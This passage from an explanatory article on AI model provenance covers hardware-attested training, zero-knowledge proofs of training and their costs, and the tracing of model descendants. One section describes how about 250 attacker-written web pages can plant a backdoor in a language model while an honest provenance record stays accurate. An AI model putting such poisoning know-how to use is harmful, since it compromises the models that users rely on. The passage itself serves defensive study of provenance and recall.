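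Training data caused a problem because a large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory. The program has to read it from an ordinary disk in random order, and an attacker who controls the disk could swap a record after the program had hashed the whole file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment it reads it, together with the record's position in the dataset, and multiplies the results:

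dataset hash = h(record 1, position 1) × h(record 2, position 2) × … × h(record n, position n)

The multiplication is modulo a large prime, which keeps the result to a fixed size. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so any random order gives the same dataset hash. The hash changes if the disk supplies a different record, or the right record from the wrong position.

The extra time was small:

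| Task | Model | Without the record | With the record | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Training a LoRA adapter | Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
| Quantising | Llama 3.1 8B | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |

When the dataset was small enough to stay in protected memory, the increase for training and fine-tuning fell below 0.3%. The increase was much larger for data preparation, which took 379 seconds instead of 236 for 1% of a book collection.

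These figures leave out the overhead of using the protected area, because both sets of runs used it. Spoczynski and colleagues cite earlier work that put that overhead below 10% for models such as Llama 2 on Intel processors. In their own test on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, keeping records added less than 8% to training time, but the records didn't cover the graphics processor.

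The tests are also much smaller in scale than the work labs do. Kimi K2.6 has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the largest model that Chantasantitam and colleagues trained from scratch. They leave multi-machine training, which every large model needs, to future work.

Hardware attestation moves trust from the developer to Intel and NVIDIA, and to whoever has physical access to the machine. PAL\*M's security analysis excludes physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the wires between the processor and its memory. This is a serious gap if the developer owns the machine, because the record is supposed to remove the need to trust the developer. A training run on a cloud company's hardware would be more convincing.

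### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust any hardware. It lets someone prove the result of a calculation without revealing the private data behind it. A developer could use one to prove that an agreed training procedure, applied to a fixed dataset, produced a model's exact weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the procedure would have to be public, which some labs would dislike.

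The obstacle is the amount of computation required, because a model learns through a long series of small updates and the proof has to cover all the arithmetic in each one.

| System | Largest model | What it proves | Time to generate the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | 10 million parameters | One training update | 882 seconds |
| zkLoRA (2025) | 13 billion parameters | One LoRA update on one example | 249 seconds |
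| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion parameters | One test of the finished model | 131 seconds |

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) greatly increased the scale of training proofs by proving only the training of an adapter. On the 13-billion-parameter model, each example takes 249 seconds to prove, plus 554 seconds of cryptographic preparation, for a total of 803 seconds. The Llama adapter in the hardware experiment was trained on about 52,000 examples in under four and a half hours. Proving a run with that many examples on the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 16 months on one graphics processor. Checking one update takes 3.7 seconds, so checking all of them separately would take more than two days.

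In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the full training of a language model takes too much computation to be practical, so they prove the model's test performance instead. The developer first commits to a set of weights by publishing a value that fixes them without revealing them. An auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well those weights perform on them. The developer can't tune the model to the questions because the weights are already fixed. The reported proving time of 131 seconds is the sum of separately measured components, not the time for one complete proof.

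This approach could help regulators examine a closed model. It adds little for an open-weight one, because anyone who has the weights can run the test themselves. It also proves nothing about how the developer trained the model.

*Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) also considers proof-of-learning, in which the developer keeps evidence from the training run for others to check. The paper concludes that this isn't robust enough and that zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation, so for now users have to trust someone's word about where a large model came from. That could be the word of a training service, an auditor or a chip manufacturer instead of the developer.

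### An honest record of poisoned data

Even if all of these problems were solved, a model with a complete and accurate provenance record could still contain a backdoor. Suppose a lab collects a dataset from the public web, hashes every file, trains on attested hardware and publishes a complete record, and nobody lies or tampers with anything. The dataset could still include 250 web pages that an attacker wrote to plant a backdoor, about as many as it took in the experiments by Anthropic and its partners.

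If a lab trained a model on poisoned pages that gave it a backdoor, the provenance record would still be accurate. The dataset's hash would cover the poisoned pages and confirm that the lab trained on exactly those pages. *Can Open Be Too Open?* makes the same point about models whose developers publish everything. A user with the full data and training code would still find it hard to recognise a poisoned model, because the training data is too vast to inspect thoroughly, even with automatic tools, and the weights have no clear connection to the behaviour they produce.

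A provenance record can rule out some attacks, such as a change to the dataset between collection and training, but it can't rule out harm that was in the data from the start. Software has a similar problem, as the xz backdoor showed, but a reviewer can at least eventually find the malicious lines of code and understand them.

### Tracing and recalling affected models

The best reply to this objection is that records are useful after someone discovers a problem. Suppose researchers find the 250 poisoned pages a year later. With complete records, a hub could find every base model trained on the dataset containing them, every fine-tune of those models and every quantised copy, and put a warning on all of them the same day.

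Provenance records are needed because one model can have well over a hundred descendants, as IBM's Granite 3.1 does. For now, a hub would have to trace them by using the base-model field or comparing the weights of millions of models. Google made a similar argument in 2023, saying that if training software had a flaw, developers could use records to quickly identify which models they needed to retrain.

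A provenance record could help outsiders check how a model was trained even if the lab keeps its data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which lets a developer commit to a dataset and prove that the model came from it. An auditor can later ask a question about the committed data, such as whether it contains a certain web page, and get a provably correct answer without seeing the rest. Like other proofs of training, ZkAudit is impractical for large models. The largest model in its published results had 3.5 million parameters and needed 328 seconds of proving for each update.

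Tracing also has gaps. Labs usually filter a dataset and mix it with others. The result has a new hash, so the search works only if the lab also recorded the original datasets. An uploader can hide a model's ancestry by not publishing a record. A warning on a hub doesn't reach a company that has already downloaded the model unless the company's software checks for recalls.

Fixing an affected model is harder than finding it. A programmer can usually repair a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines, but *Can Open Be Too Open?* predicts that a robust fix for a language model would probably require retraining. The lab could afford to retrain the base model, but the hobbyist who made the quantised copy would have to wait for the lab to do that and for the company to fine-tune the new model, then repeat the conversion.
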